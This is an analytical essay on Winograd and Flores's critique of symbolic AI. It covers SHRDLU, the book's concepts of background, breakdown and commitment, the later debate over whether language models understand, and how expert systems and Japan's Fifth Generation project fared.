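# Winograd and Flores's case against symbolic AI, expert systems and the Fifth Generation project

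## The book, its authors and the kind of AI it judged

*Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986) is a book about the design of computers by Terry Winograd, an American computer scientist, and Fernando Flores, a Chilean engineer and former government minister. They argue that computer programs cannot understand language or be intelligent. They also argue that expert systems (programs that apply specialists' rules to narrow problems) and Japan's Fifth Generation project were oversold, and that designers would do better to build tools to support people's work and conversation. They were criticizing the AI of their time, in which programmers wrote symbols and rules by hand for a machine to follow. Winograd had made his name with such a program. The journalist John Markoff later called him "the first high-profile deserter from the world of AI", a phrase repeated in *Siri, Who Is Terry Winograd?*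 (2017), a profile in strategy+business.

### A program that talked about blocks

The program was SHRDLU, which Winograd wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 1968 and 1970. A person typed English sentences, and SHRDLU typed replies and moved things about in a toy world on a screen, which contained a table, a box, coloured blocks and pyramids, and a simulated hand. In *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (2002), Winograd told Morten Thanning Vendelø that Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, had wanted a program about children's stories because he thought they were simpler than stories for adults. Winograd was not sure they were, and he wanted something more concrete. Others in the laboratory were already building robot arms that moved real blocks.

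*A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) includes a dialogue that shows some of what SHRDLU could do. When the user starts to ask about a "steeple", the program interrupts to say that it does not know the word. The user then defines a steeple as a stack which contains two green cubes and a pyramid. Asked whether there are any steeples now, SHRDLU answers no. Told to build one, it clears off a large green cube and stacks the two green cubes and a tall red pyramid. SHRDLU needed only the one-sentence definition to check the scene for steeples and plan how to build one.

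SHRDLU managed this with a store of simple statements (B1 is a block, B1 is red, B2 supports B3) and three sets of procedures that worked together, for grammar, meaning and deduction. Given the command "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", the grammar procedures first treat "the blue pyramid on the block" as the name of one thing. The meaning procedures search the store for such a thing and find none. The grammar procedures then parse the command again, with "the blue pyramid" as the thing to move and "on the block in the box" as the place to put it.

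Winograd kept the world small on purpose. He wrote that it would be "folly" to try to give a program all the knowledge that a person brings to a conversation. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert thought of such small domains as "microworlds". Alexander Riegler recounts in *Konstruierte Illusionen* that researchers hoped to enlarge them step by step until they reached everyday common sense.

Winograd's own paper already contained a reason to doubt SHRDLU's approach. Suppose someone says, "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." Most listeners will assume the bottle broke. If the speaker has just asked for the tool box, though, they will assume the table broke, since nobody mends a Coke bottle. If the speaker has just asked for the furniture polish, it was the bottle again, since people polish a stained table and not a smashed one. The table could even have broken and been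 repaired, with the polish needed to hide the marks, but then the speaker would almost surely have mentioned the repair. The listener has to work out what the speaker means, and any knowledge about bottles, tables or people may matter. The blocks world had hardly raised this difficulty, because nobody in it had everyday purposes such as mending or polishing furniture. Winograd conceded that the rules in SHRDLU "touch only the tiniest bit of the relevant knowledge".

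Winograd moved to Stanford in 1973 and tried to do better with KRL, a language for representing knowledge, which he worked on at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. The project went badly, partly because the computers were too weak, according to strategy+business. Riegler gives a deeper cause: Winograd was trying to build meaning out of syntactic elements, and found that no programmer could foresee all the cases. Faster hardware would solve the first problem but not the second. Winograd came to hold the second view, and he now regards the old complaint that SHRDLU was too narrow to count as intelligent as "a perfectly legitimate critique".

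### Flores, and how the book came about

Flores came to the same doubts through his work in government. He directed Chile's state-owned corporations under President Salvador Allende between 1970 and 1973, and served as minister of economics and then of finance. With the British management theorist Stafford Beer, he set up Cybersyn, a project that used computers to plan and steer the national economy in real time. Juha Himanka reports in *Ohjelmoinnin fenomenologisista lähtökohdista* that the system helped limit the damage from nationwide strikes, but Augusto Pinochet's 1973 coup ended the project before anyone could tell whether it would have worked as a whole.

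The new regime imprisoned Flores for three years. He spent them reading philosophy and biology that friends and family smuggled in, and according to Himanka, he lost his faith in cybernetics there. Amnesty International took up his case. The Chilean authorities would release him only if he had a job abroad, so two Stanford professors found him one in the university's computer science department. Winograd, who taught there, had never heard of Flores until a Chilean scientist asked how Flores was doing. Flores lent Winograd a book on the philosophy of science. They wrote a paper together, then a monograph, and after ten years the book. Meanwhile, they went to informal lunches at Berkeley with Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had attacked AI for years, and John Searle, a philosopher of language.

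### Symbols and rules

Winograd and Flores judged the approach now called symbolic AI. Hubert L. Dreyfus and Stuart E. Dreyfus trace it to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had concluded by 1955 that the strings of bits in a computer could stand for anything, including features of the real world, and not just numbers. A program could then serve as rules relating these symbols, so that the machine could infer further facts about the things they stand for. The statement in SHRDLU that B2 supports B3 is a symbol structure in this sense.

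Twenty years later the idea had become a hypothesis about minds in general. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon define a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols, which are physical patterns, and arranges them into larger expressions. The machine also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. The system interprets an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. Any general-purpose computer comes close to fitting this definition.

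Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action", by which they meant action of the same scope as a human being's. "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organised further to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will prove on analysis to be a symbol system. They offered this as an empirical claim that could turn out false, and compared it with the doctrine that all living things consist of cells.

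Either half of the claim could be true without the other. Winograd told Vendelø that he regards thinking as a purely mechanical process, with nothing in it beyond the motion of molecules in the brain. But he does not believe that a person who thinks of a dog activates something like a computer's symbol for "dog". This view contradicts "necessary" but not "sufficient", so the book needed a further argument against programs made of symbols. Since he considers thinking mechanical, that argument could not rest on a soul or on some special ingredient of living matter.

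Most people outside the laboratories met symbolic AI through expert systems. To build one, a programmer interviews a specialist and writes down what the specialist knows as rules of the form "if these things hold, conclude that". In an invented example with no medical authority, a doctor's advice might yield the rule "if the patient has a fever, white patches on the tonsils and swollen glands in the neck, and does not have a cough, conclude that the patient has a streptococcal throat infection". A second rule might be "if the patient has a streptococcal infection and no allergy to penicillin, recommend penicillin".

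A nine-year-old girl comes in with a temperature of 39 degrees and a sore throat. The program prompts for each fact in turn, and a nurse enters that the girl has a fever, white patches and swollen glands but no cough. All four conditions of the first rule match, so the program adds "streptococcal infection" to its list of facts about her. That fact meets one condition of the second rule, and her record shows no allergy, so the program prints its recommendation. A throat swab later confirms the infection. The program can also print the two rules it used if the doctor wants to check them. Real systems of the period chained together several thousand such rules, according to Riegler, but they worked on the same principle. It bothered Winograd and Flores that the program contains nothing about throats or children beyond these few conditions.

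### The book's vocabulary

Winograd and Flores trace this way of building programs to what they call the **rationalistic tradition**, the view that thinking consists of manipulating representations of objective facts by rules. On this view, all thinking fundamentally works like choosing a flat by listing four candidates, scoring each for rent, size and distance from work, and taking the one with the highest total. Winograd and Flores do not deny that people sometimes think this way, but they object that the method starts too late, when the four flats are already on the list. In a passage about managers, which Claire O'Malley quotes in *Book Reviews*, they write that "the hard part" is understanding how the relevant alternatives "come into being".

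Winograd and Flores coined the name. They opposed the idea behind it by drawing on the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana, who held that a nervous system changes its structure through a history of interactions with its surroundings, rather than storing pictures of them. Similarly, an old shoe comes to fit its owner's foot without containing a description of it.

O'Malley thought that the book made a straw man of AI, at least of its work on language. The objection has some merit, but one leading figure, John McCarthy, did not mind being called a rationalist. McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI laboratory, restated his programme that spring in a note titled *The rationalist approach to AI* (1986). Under this programme, the designer represents what a robot knows about the world as sentences of mathematical logic. In a second note, *Winograd's vagueness* (1986), he said he would have defended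 the "rationalistic orientation" against the book "had Winograd bothered to present some of the attack". He still granted that some of the book's examples were real problems for the logical methods then in use.

**Background** means the shared practices and assumptions, never fully stated, against which words and actions make sense. A host who tells a guest to bring a bottle does not add that it should be full, that it should hold something to drink, or that the other guests will expect a share. Winograd and Flores take the idea from Martin Heidegger and his pupil Hans-Georg Gadamer. Gadamer rehabilitated the word "prejudice" to describe it, arguing that nothing a person meets could mean anything to them without some prior leaning. Winograd and Flores conclude that our implicit beliefs "cannot all be made explicit". O'Malley reasonably asks whether this is a point of logic, so that no list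 of assumptions could ever be complete, or only a practical point, that the list would be very long. An engineer can accept the second reading, and much of the dispute over language depends on which reading is right.

A **breakdown** is an interruption of smooth activity that makes people notice and describe what they had taken for granted. The idea and its standard example come from Heidegger. A carpenter driving in a nail attends to the job and doesn't need to picture the hammer, which is "ready-to-hand". If the head works loose, the hammer becomes "present-at-hand", an object with a head, a handle and a fault. On this account, skilled use comes before descriptions of things and their properties. Rafael Capurro (1992), in *Informatics and Hermeneutics*, objects that Heidegger's view was subtler. Heidegger distinguished tools that are broken, missing or in the way, and in none of these cases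 does the tool turn into a mere thing. Instead, the disturbance reveals the whole web of purposes in which the tool had its place. Capurro also finds it odd to combine Heidegger, for whom people are always already outside among things, with Maturana, whose organisms keep producing their own boundaries. Both objections look sound as scholarship, but they do less damage to the book's use of the idea, which requires only that people cope with things before they describe them, and that they describe them only in part.

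**Blindness** is closely related to breakdown. It is the limit a system inherits when its designers choose in advance which objects and properties it can represent. A school register that marks pupils only as present or absent, for example, cannot record that a boy slept through every lesson. Winograd and Flores draw on Heidegger here too, and they do not treat blindness as a mistake. In a passage reproduced in Rutgers University's *Creativity And Commitment*, a set of course notes with long extracts from the book, they call it "necessary and inescapable" in all reflective thought. A person can work around the register by writing a note to the parents, but they hold that a program cannot go beyond the terms its programmer gave it. Their example is DOCTOR, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by rephrasing the user's sentences. Given "I am swallowing poison", it would reply by asking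 how long the user had been swallowing poison.

The last term, **commitment**, comes from the study of language. In lectures published in 1962, after his death, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people do things by speaking as well as describe things, and Searle developed this into a theory of "speech acts". A commitment is what a speaker takes on in such an act. A father who says "I'll fetch the children at four" takes on a duty rather than predicting his own movements, and the mother stops looking for someone else to go. Plain statements carry commitments too. Someone who tells a stranger that the last train leaves at 11.40 owes some explanation if it left at 11.10. On O'Malley's reading, Winograd and Flores went further than Austin and Searle by making the listener a party to the commitment and by giving up the hope of stating what an utterance means apart from its context.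 They also insisted that a computer "can never enter into a commitment", though it can pass on the commitments of the people who designed it.

### The plan of the book

These ideas fill the first of the book's three parts. The second applies them to AI, and the third to the design of software for offices and organisations. A reader on the cataloguing site LibraryThing outlines the book and describes those two parts as "almost independent" of each other. That seems right, because someone could accept the advice on design and still expect machines to think one day.

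Winograd and Flores themselves put design first. In the preface they list some old questions, including whether computers can think and whether they can understand language, and explain that they take these up "not so much to solve them as to dissolve them". They think such questions arise only within a certain picture of thought and language, and that a reader who gives up the picture will want to ask instead what machines would suit human purposes. They did not entirely keep to this, because the book also answers one of the old questions. It states flatly, in a line quoted by strategy+business, that "one cannot construct machines that either exhibit or successfully model intelligent behavior".

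## Whether a program can understand language or be intelligent

Winograd and Flores answer no on both counts. They give their reasons in chapter 8, on intelligence, and chapter 9, on language. Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. Before a program can do anything, its designers must fix a representation. They choose the objects, properties and relations that the program can record.
2. This choice creates blindness, because the program cannot take account of anything the designers left out.
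3. Intelligence means acting well when nobody has defined the problem in advance. That includes noticing that the usual description of a situation no longer fits it.
4. A program works only within its designers' description, so it is not intelligent.
5. What words mean depends on the background that speaker and listener share, and on the commitments they take on by talking.
6. A program has no such background and cannot take on commitments, so it does not understand language.

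Steps 1 and 2 are close to true by definition for a program like SHRDLU, whose whole world consisted of the blocks and relations that Winograd had written into it. Step 3 is more open to dispute. Winograd later illustrated it in his 1991 essay *Thinking Machines*, reprinted in Informatica's *Mind <> Computer* (1995), with a remark by the computer scientist Anatol Holt that a brilliant chess move does not show intelligence if the house is burning down and the room is filling with smoke. A designer could connect a chess program to a smoke detector, but the designer, rather than the program, would have noticed the problem, and the program would still be unprepared for other dangers, such as a flood.

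### Water in the refrigerator

Winograd and Flores use an imagined conversation to show how meaning depends on background. One person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and the other says yes. The first looks, sees none and asks where it is. The other replies that it is in the cells of the aubergine. The answer is chemically true but useless to someone who wants a drink. It would help someone who kept photographic film in the refrigerator and was looking for sources of damp.

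Suppose a programmer tries to handle this with rules. The program stores the facts that the aubergine is in the refrigerator and that aubergines contain water, and a rule that whatever is inside a thing is also inside the place where that thing is kept. It therefore prints "yes". To prevent this, the programmer restricts "water" to liquid in a container whenever the person asking is thirsty. Now the program needs rules for telling who is thirsty and for handling a tray of ice or a jug with flowers in it. Each new rule brings in further words, such as "container", that cause the same trouble.

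Winograd gives a hospital example in the 1991 essay. A doctor asks a nurse, "Is the patient eating?" Before an examination, the question may mean "is she eating at this moment?" If the patient is being treated for anorexia, it may mean "has she eaten some minimum in the past day?", and after surgery it may mean "has she taken anything by mouth?" The nurse usually answers the right question without consciously choosing among these meanings. But a rule that begins "if the patient is eating" needs one fixed meaning, or different people will write inconsistent rules. Programmers can split the term into narrower ones, but only for the cases they anticipate.

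The refrigerator story is also about commitment. The person who mentions the aubergine probably knew what the question meant, which is why the answer is annoying. By saying yes, this person gave the other reason to expect a drink, and now owes an explanation or an apology. A program with more knowledge might avoid the mistake, but Winograd and Flores would say that it still could not owe anyone an apology.

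### Two lines of reply

In 1987 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed four reviews of the book with a response by Winograd and Flores. One reviewer, William Clancey, who built expert systems himself, judged that the book opposed illusions about technology rather than technology itself, and Winograd and Flores quoted the remark with approval. They explained the reviewers' disagreements by their own theory that readers understand a text differently because they bring different backgrounds to it. This explanation is consistent with the book but a little too convenient, since it would account for a disagreement equally well if the reviewer had found a real mistake. Winograd and Flores also refused to define the rationalistic tradition precisely, arguing that a tradition can be powerful without having clear edges.

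Thomas Gordon, a lawyer working in AI at Germany's national research centre for computer science, used the book's philosophy to argue against its conclusion. Winograd and Flores hold that words have no fixed meaning apart from their use. Gordon (1992) argued in *Artificial Intelligence* that "intelligence" therefore has no fixed meaning either, so they cannot rule out applying it to machines. He thought they reached their verdict by restricting intelligence to the human kind, the sort of definition they tell others to give up. Some of his colleagues were trying to build a robot as intelligent as a lizard, and nothing in the book showed that they would fail.

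Gordon took his alternative from the law. A statute may use the term "reasonable cause" without defining it, and the courts work out what it covers case by case. He proposed judging AI systems in a similar way, by whether customers keep finding them useful, by experiment, or, where a system makes decisions about people, by letting those people challenge its decisions.

Gordon seems right that step 3 cannot settle what everyone must mean by "intelligence". But part of the argument still stands, because it concerns what a program does and doesn't depend on that word. People can test whether a program can cope with a situation its designers did not foresee, even if they disagree about what to call that ability.

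### Hand-written rules or all computation

Steps 1 and 2 concern designers who choose a representation by hand. Read narrowly, the argument limits symbolic AI and hardly applies to a machine that gets its distinctions in some other way. But Winograd and Flores concluded much more broadly that nobody can construct intelligent machines and that a computer can never enter into a commitment. If those statements hold without exception, a neural network cannot understand anything either, because it also runs as a program on a computer.

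Some learning programs adjust the weights they give to features of a position in a board game, and others build new concepts out of elements supplied by the programmer. Winograd and Flores held that both kinds stay within the programmer's choices. They were more open, at least in principle, to systems whose whole structure might change through interaction with their surroundings, but they saw little sign that anyone could build an interesting one.

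By 1991 Winograd was clearly defending the narrow reading. He wrote that AI "as now conceived" was limited to the kind of intelligence found in a bureaucracy. A clerk who applies rules without interpreting them is quick and predictable but cannot handle a case the rules do not cover. The clerk also stops feeling responsible for the result, and Winograd expected users of expert systems to disclaim responsibility in the same way, by saying "That's what the knowledge base says."

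In the same essay he asked whether any machine could be intelligent. He answered that if "machine" covers every physical device that obeys causal laws, then our brains may be machines too, and computer research will not settle the question. He was strongly sceptical only about machines in the sense of Newell and Simon's physical symbol systems. He also considered neural networks, which learn from examples, and wrote that the problem of blindness "need not apply to a system that has developed through situated experience". But he called the neural networks of the time "brash unproved hypotheses" and compared people who hoped to get intelligence from them to alchemists.

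Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, whose paper Informatica printed beside Winograd's, doubted that learning removes the difficulty. A network trained on a few examples could generalise from them in many ways, so its designers choose an architecture that permits only the generalisations they consider reasonable. The Dreyfuses suspected that a network could not generalise as people do without human needs and emotions and something like a human body. This is a better objection than the complaint that networks are just more computation, because it gives a reason to expect them to fail outside the settings their designers had in mind.

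### What language models do with context

Winograd's scepticism applies to programs whose knowledge people write out as rules, and he exempts systems that learn by living and acting in the world. Language models belong to neither group. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, developers first train a neural network on billions of words to predict which words come next. People then score a large number of its answers. A second network learns to predict those scores, and the developers use it to adjust the first.

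No one defines "water" or "eating" at any stage of building a language model. The developers choose the architecture and the training text, but they do not list the situations in which water in an aubergine counts as water. Suppose a refrigerator holds only an aubergine, and a current model is asked whether there is any water in the refrigerator. The model will say there is nothing to drink if it is told that a thirsty guest is asking, but it will mention the aubergine if the person asking is worried about damp film.

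Models also cope with tasks that nobody specified in advance. Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the industry, recounts in the Boston Review (2024) how he made a language-learning application in less than an afternoon without knowing how to program. ChatGPT wrote the code. The application produced short stories in six languages, with audio, and kept repeating words he found hard, such as the German for "forgetfulness". OpenAI's engineers had not planned for this use. Morozov observes that the new systems work on principles far removed from those the philosophical sceptics attacked, and that the view that AI could never succeed "seems in crisis". That view has failed as a prediction about performance, because programs now do every day the kind of thing that step 4 ruled out.

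A sceptic can still question how reliably they do it. Morozov himself notes that systems that summarise patient records and suggest treatments to doctors still make mistakes and need careful oversight. These mistakes matter to anyone who relies on a model, but they are weak evidence of blindness in the book's sense. A program with no way to represent ice would be wrong about ice every time, whereas a language model may answer one question correctly and then get a nearly identical one wrong.

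### Knowledge that nobody writes down

A stronger objection is that models learn from text, and much of what people know is never written down. The Communications of the ACM column grants that models imitate conversation impressively, but argues that a machine is unlikely to recover people's background from their writing, because people are mostly unaware of that background and so cannot write about it.

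The computer scientist Peter Denning makes a similar case in his book *Turing's Mistake* (2026). According to the publisher's announcement, Taylor & Francis' *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, Alan Turing's mistake was to assume that human intelligence can exist without a body. Denning names five areas of knowledge that machine learning cannot acquire, according to InternetUA's *ШІ ніколи не стане людиною* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the book: common sense, everyday dealings with people and things, feelings, practical skill, and culture. A great violinist cannot put the feel of playing into words for a pupil, and a robot that copied the violinist's movements would still have no body with which to feel the beauty of the music.

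The violinist is a good example, but common sense is not, because people's assumptions shape what they write even when they don't state them. Hardly anyone writes that a guest who brings a bottle to a party should bring a full one, but a reader can work out the rule from enough jokes about guests who bring empty ones. The refrigerator question depends on this kind of background knowledge, and models can now answer it. InternetUA reports that Denning also believes networks of AI agents are developing tacit knowledge of their own that people cannot read. If he is right, machines can have tacit knowledge, and his argument has to rest on human tacit knowledge in particular.

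### Whether commitment is something a program could perform

Better performance does not obviously answer step 6. If a shop's language model promises a customer a refund and the money never comes, the customer will pursue the shop. The Communications of the ACM column argues that the model itself has committed to nothing, because people hold its designers responsible when it fails or causes damage. Winograd and Flores had made much the same point when they allowed that a computer can pass on the commitments of the people who designed it.

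This seems correct about who owes the refund, but it is weaker as evidence about understanding. If a six-year-old promises to be careful and then breaks a neighbour's window, the parents pay for the glass, but nobody concludes that the child did not understand the promise. Distinguishing the child from the model requires a further fact about the child, such as that the child minds having broken a promise.

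Winograd himself now holds roughly this view. In *Machines of Caring Grace* (2024), he repeats the philosopher John Haugeland's complaint that computers "don't give a damn" and applies it to language models as much as to older programs. His talk slides, *What's up with AI* (2025), list ten possible differences between people and computers, including intelligence and understanding, and then add an eleventh, care. He told The Almanac, a Californian newspaper, that AI is "tremendously useful in an operational sense" and that people should keep it away from tasks where human care is what matters.

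In 1986 Winograd and Flores said that machines could not be intelligent. Winograd now insists that care is not a form of intelligence, so in his view a machine's failure to care no longer shows that it lacks intelligence.

Others still connect the two. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, draws on Heidegger to argue that nothing can understand unless it cares about its world and can take responsibility. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who also reviewed the book in 1987, holds that the important differences between people and machines have remained through every change of technique. In *Why Computers Still Can't Chat*, Suchman (2026) locates these differences in how people make sense to one another as they go along, in open-ended situations, and denies that this can be turned into digital input.

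Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, take the broad reading furthest and cite Winograd and Flores in support. They argue that computation is a description an observer applies to a physical system, much as a map describes a territory, whereas consciousness depends on the physical processes themselves, particularly metabolism. In their view, adding cameras and motors would not make a program conscious, because it would still receive only numbers. They allow that some other kind of artificial system could be conscious. Even if they are right about consciousness, a model might still grasp what a question means, unless understanding requires consciousness.

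### The case that models do understand, and what could decide it

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports a survey of 480 language researchers, 51% of whom agreed that a model trained only on text could someday understand language in some non-trivial sense. In a 2021 essay, Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas had made the stronger claim that what such models do with statistics amounts to understanding in any falsifiable sense.

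Agüera y Arcas also replied to those who think a model needs a body and senses. Slides by Bender (2026), a linguist who opposes him, describe how he used the writings of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to argue that people don't need any particular sense to form concepts. Bender finds the same argument in a comment that Chen and colleagues published in *Nature* in February 2026. She objects that the argument does not show that models have inner lives or relationships, and that the comparison demeans deafblind people. The argument works against the claim that sight or hearing is essential, but Keller had touch, a body and a teacher, so it does little to weaken Denning's position.

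Some of these claims can be tested. If Denning is right about unwritten knowledge, models should do noticeably worse than apprentices on matters that people in a trade know but have never recorded, and the gap should not close as models improve. To examine Suchman's view, researchers could watch people and models work together for months, and see which of them notices misunderstandings between them and how they fix them. Researchers could also give a model a budget and a long memory, and see whether it keeps a promise that has become expensive when it has no sign that anyone will check.

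Good results would persuade some sceptics, but probably not Lemelin or Bishop and Nasuto. They could reply that the model had kept its promise without caring about it, or without experiencing anything. Agüera y Arcas would answer that a difference no test could reveal is not worth arguing over. The two sides would then agree on everything the model does and disagree only about what to call "understanding", the kind of question Gordon said nobody could settle in the abstract.

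## Expert systems and the Fifth Generation project: the forecasts and the results

People can check whether a machine did what its backers promised, even though they may never agree on what "understanding" means. In the early 1980s, some of the largest promises concerned Japan's Fifth Generation project, which the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched in 1982. Tohru Moto-oka, a professor at Tokyo University and the project's titular head, wrote that the new computers "will take the place of man in the area of physical labor" and that "distortions in values will be eliminated".

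Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had cofounded two companies selling AI software, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck described the project to American readers in *The Fifth Generation* (1983). According to the book's jacket, the machines would "reason, draw conclusions, make judgments, and even understand the written and spoken word". Feigenbaum and McCorduck imagined a robot that would bathe and feed old people, ask to hear their favourite stories again, and mean it. They wanted the United States to answer Japan with a programme on the scale of the moon landing.

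Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote DOCTOR, quoted these passages with horror in The New York Review of Books. He recalled that Newell and Simon had announced in 1958 that the world already contained "machines that think, that learn and that create". He predicted that the Japanese would build "some remarkable hardware" within ten years but had very little chance of building machines that judge or understand in the usual sense of the words.

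The engineers had a more definite plan. MITI and the Japanese computer firms set up an institute, ICOT, to build machines for what its *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* calls "logical inference using knowledgebases". The engineers chose logic programming, in which a program is a set of statements and the computer answers a question by proving something from them. A programmer might state that Ann is Ben's mother, that Ben is Cleo's father, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent. If asked for Cleo's grandparents, the computer can prove that Ann is one without the programmer spelling out the search. Because Cleo has two parents, two processors can search both sides of her family at the same time.

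The planners wanted a parallel machine that could make between 100 million and a billion such inferences a second, compared with about 100,000 for a workstation of the time. People would talk to the new machine in ordinary language. According to a history of the project from San José State University, the operating system was supposed to "ferret out what the user wanted and then do it".

### The 1985 panel

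Winograd and Flores discuss both expert systems and the Japanese project in chapter 10 of their book. Winograd had already argued against expert systems at the 1985 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, in a statement called "The trivialization of expertise". The statement was part of a debate about how far such programs could go (Winograd, Davis and colleagues, 1985, *Expert Systems*).

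He thought the label "expert" misled people. They expect an expert to see a problem in its wider setting as well as solve it, and they may trust an "expert" program to do the same. But because of its blindness, a program cannot recognize that it is working on the wrong problem.

The two invented rules about sore throats can go wrong in this way. Suppose the next patient is a woman of forty who began taking carbimazole for an overactive thyroid six weeks ago. The nurse enters the same findings as for the nine-year-old girl, and the program again recommends penicillin. A doctor who asks what else she takes will stop the carbimazole and order an urgent blood count, because the drug occasionally destroys the white cells that fight infection. The doctor is now asking why she can't fight infections rather than which infection she has, but the program has nowhere to record the thyroid tablets that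 prompt this question. Once someone has noticed the first case, a programmer can add a rule about carbimazole the next day, but other drugs have the same effect.

Randall Davis of MIT, who had written a program to help people build and correct expert systems, defended them while granting that they were a weak technology and certain to fail sometimes. He expected them to improve. On this view, the right response to the thyroid case is to improve the rules and have a doctor check the output. That is a sensible way to run a clinic, and it doesn't contradict Winograd, because it still relies on people to notice what the rules left out.

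Stuart Dreyfus, a mathematician who had studied how people acquire skills, argued that beginners follow rules and competent people follow more rules and make plans, but experts mostly recognise a situation as similar to ones they have met and respond without rules. He concluded that a specialist asked for rules would supply the kind beginners use, and that a program built from them would not improve beyond competence.

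Brian Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, argued that when engineers show a program is "correct" relative to a model of the world, they don't show that the model fits the world. In another 1985 paper, he gave the example of an American radar station in Greenland that reported a Soviet missile attack in 1960. The radar had picked up the rising moon, which nobody had thought to include in the model.

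### MYCIN and XCON

Dreyfus's claim was the easiest to test, and a test already existed. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, used several hundred rules to identify serious infections and recommend antibiotics. In 1979, Victor Yu and colleagues published an evaluation of it using ten cases of meningitis. Eight outside specialists rated treatments proposed by MYCIN and by five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, without knowing the source of each. They found 65% of MYCIN's proposals acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the individual faculty members.

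This is strong evidence that expert systems can perform beyond mere competence, at least when choosing drugs from a written case. Dreyfus could reply that specialists do their best work at the bedside. The result is weaker evidence against Winograd, because somebody had already decided that these patients had meningitis and described them in terms MYCIN could use. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, describe MYCIN as "shallow", with no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatment cures them.

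Digital Equipment Corporation used XCON every day to check customers' orders for VAX computers, add any missing parts, and draw diagrams showing how the 90 or so components fitted together. Three earlier attempts to automate the job had failed. By 1986, according to Bobrow and colleagues, XCON was configuring over 97% of the orders for VAX-11 machines, faster and more accurately than before, and the staff were happier because they could spend their time on the interesting cases. Commonly cited estimates put the savings at $25 million a year or more. The rules had to be updated as the products changed. In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), the transcript of a meeting of expert-system pioneers, Feigenbaum gives the cost of maintaining XCON as $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars, far less than the estimated savings.

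The history of XCON nevertheless supports some of the critics' claims. Digital almost cancelled it three times, and Bobrow and colleagues blame the name "expert system", which led people to expect an "instant expert" while the prototype was still making mistakes. The program grew from about 750 rules in the prototype to about 3,500 in the finished version, and roughly half of the added rules dealt with new types of computer or new tasks, such as laying out cables. People kept redefining the problem, and XCON then solved the new version. XCON's errors also illustrate Smith's point. One standard category was a wrong description of a part in the database, from which the program could reason correctly and still produce a configuration that didn't work.

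### Why the industry faded

The companies that sold tools for building expert systems mostly disappeared or turned to other work in the 1990s. At the 2018 meeting, their founders and colleagues disagreed about why. Some blamed bad chief executives. Douglas Lenat, who had advised one of the companies, thought the tools were too complicated, and recalled customers switching off the advanced features because they didn't understand them. Paul Harmon, who had followed the industry in a newsletter, said there had never been enough demand. Feigenbaum recalled asking the head of Fujitsu's laboratories in 1987 what message to take back to America, and being told, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge."

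This remark comes closest to the book's argument, though it concerns the expense of acquiring knowledge rather than whether it can be acquired. Knowledge can be hard to acquire because specialists cannot state it, or merely because interviews take months and the results soon go out of date. The pioneers knew the second problem well, and it would have been enough to ruin a company even if Winograd and Flores were wrong about the first.

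Several of the old expert-system vendors survived by moving into "business rules", which banks and government agencies use to apply their own procedures consistently. Harmon called this a very easy kind of knowledge to capture, since the procedures were already in a rulebook. These systems do much the same work as the rule-following clerk to whom Winograd compared AI in 1991.

But some successful systems did much more than apply a rulebook. General Motors' finance arm had two people who could tell from a car dealer's accounts whether fraud or bad management was leading to bankruptcy, and they couldn't keep up with the work. The AI company Teknowledge helped turn their knowledge into a program. Shortly before a trial version was ready, a dealer's bankruptcy cost the lender $8 million. Denny Brown, who had worked at Teknowledge, recalled that the program found the problem in the dealer's books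 from about a year before the collapse. He added that building such systems took Stanford graduates with master's degrees in AI.

### What Japan got for its money

*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers. That was not an enormous sum for the industry, since IBM alone had spent about $1.5 billion on research and development in 1982. The engineers built five models of parallel inference machine. The largest had 512 processors and another had 256, according to the Information Processing Society of Japan's Computer Museum. They also wrote a parallel logic language called KL1, an operating system called PIMOS, and demonstration programs for tasks such as legal reasoning and theorem proving. ICOT reported that some programs ran dozens or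 hundreds of times faster than on a single processor.

None of these machines could hold a conversation in ordinary language. ICOT's overview still listed natural language processing among the "new fields" to which its technology would be applied. The project did not change the Japanese public's values or correct any distortions in them.

In June 1992 foreign researchers came to Tokyo to evaluate the project. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, judged it "an outstanding success" for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing machines and software. He also credited it with training hundreds of young Japanese researchers and prompting similar programmes in America and Europe. He put its economic impact so far at "probably close to zero", but thought economic impact was the wrong measure for basic research.

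Bibel had shared the project leader's vision of logic since 1979, and other judges were also friendly to the project. Shapiro (1992, in *Report*), who had designed an influential parallel logic language while visiting ICOT, called the speakers at the evaluation workshop the "Logic Programming Mafia" and described them standing up one after another to ask MITI for more time. Yet most of these friendly judges admitted that the hardware mattered less than the software, and some called the investment in hardware a mistake. All seemed to agree that the software had less influence because it ran only on ICOT's own machines.

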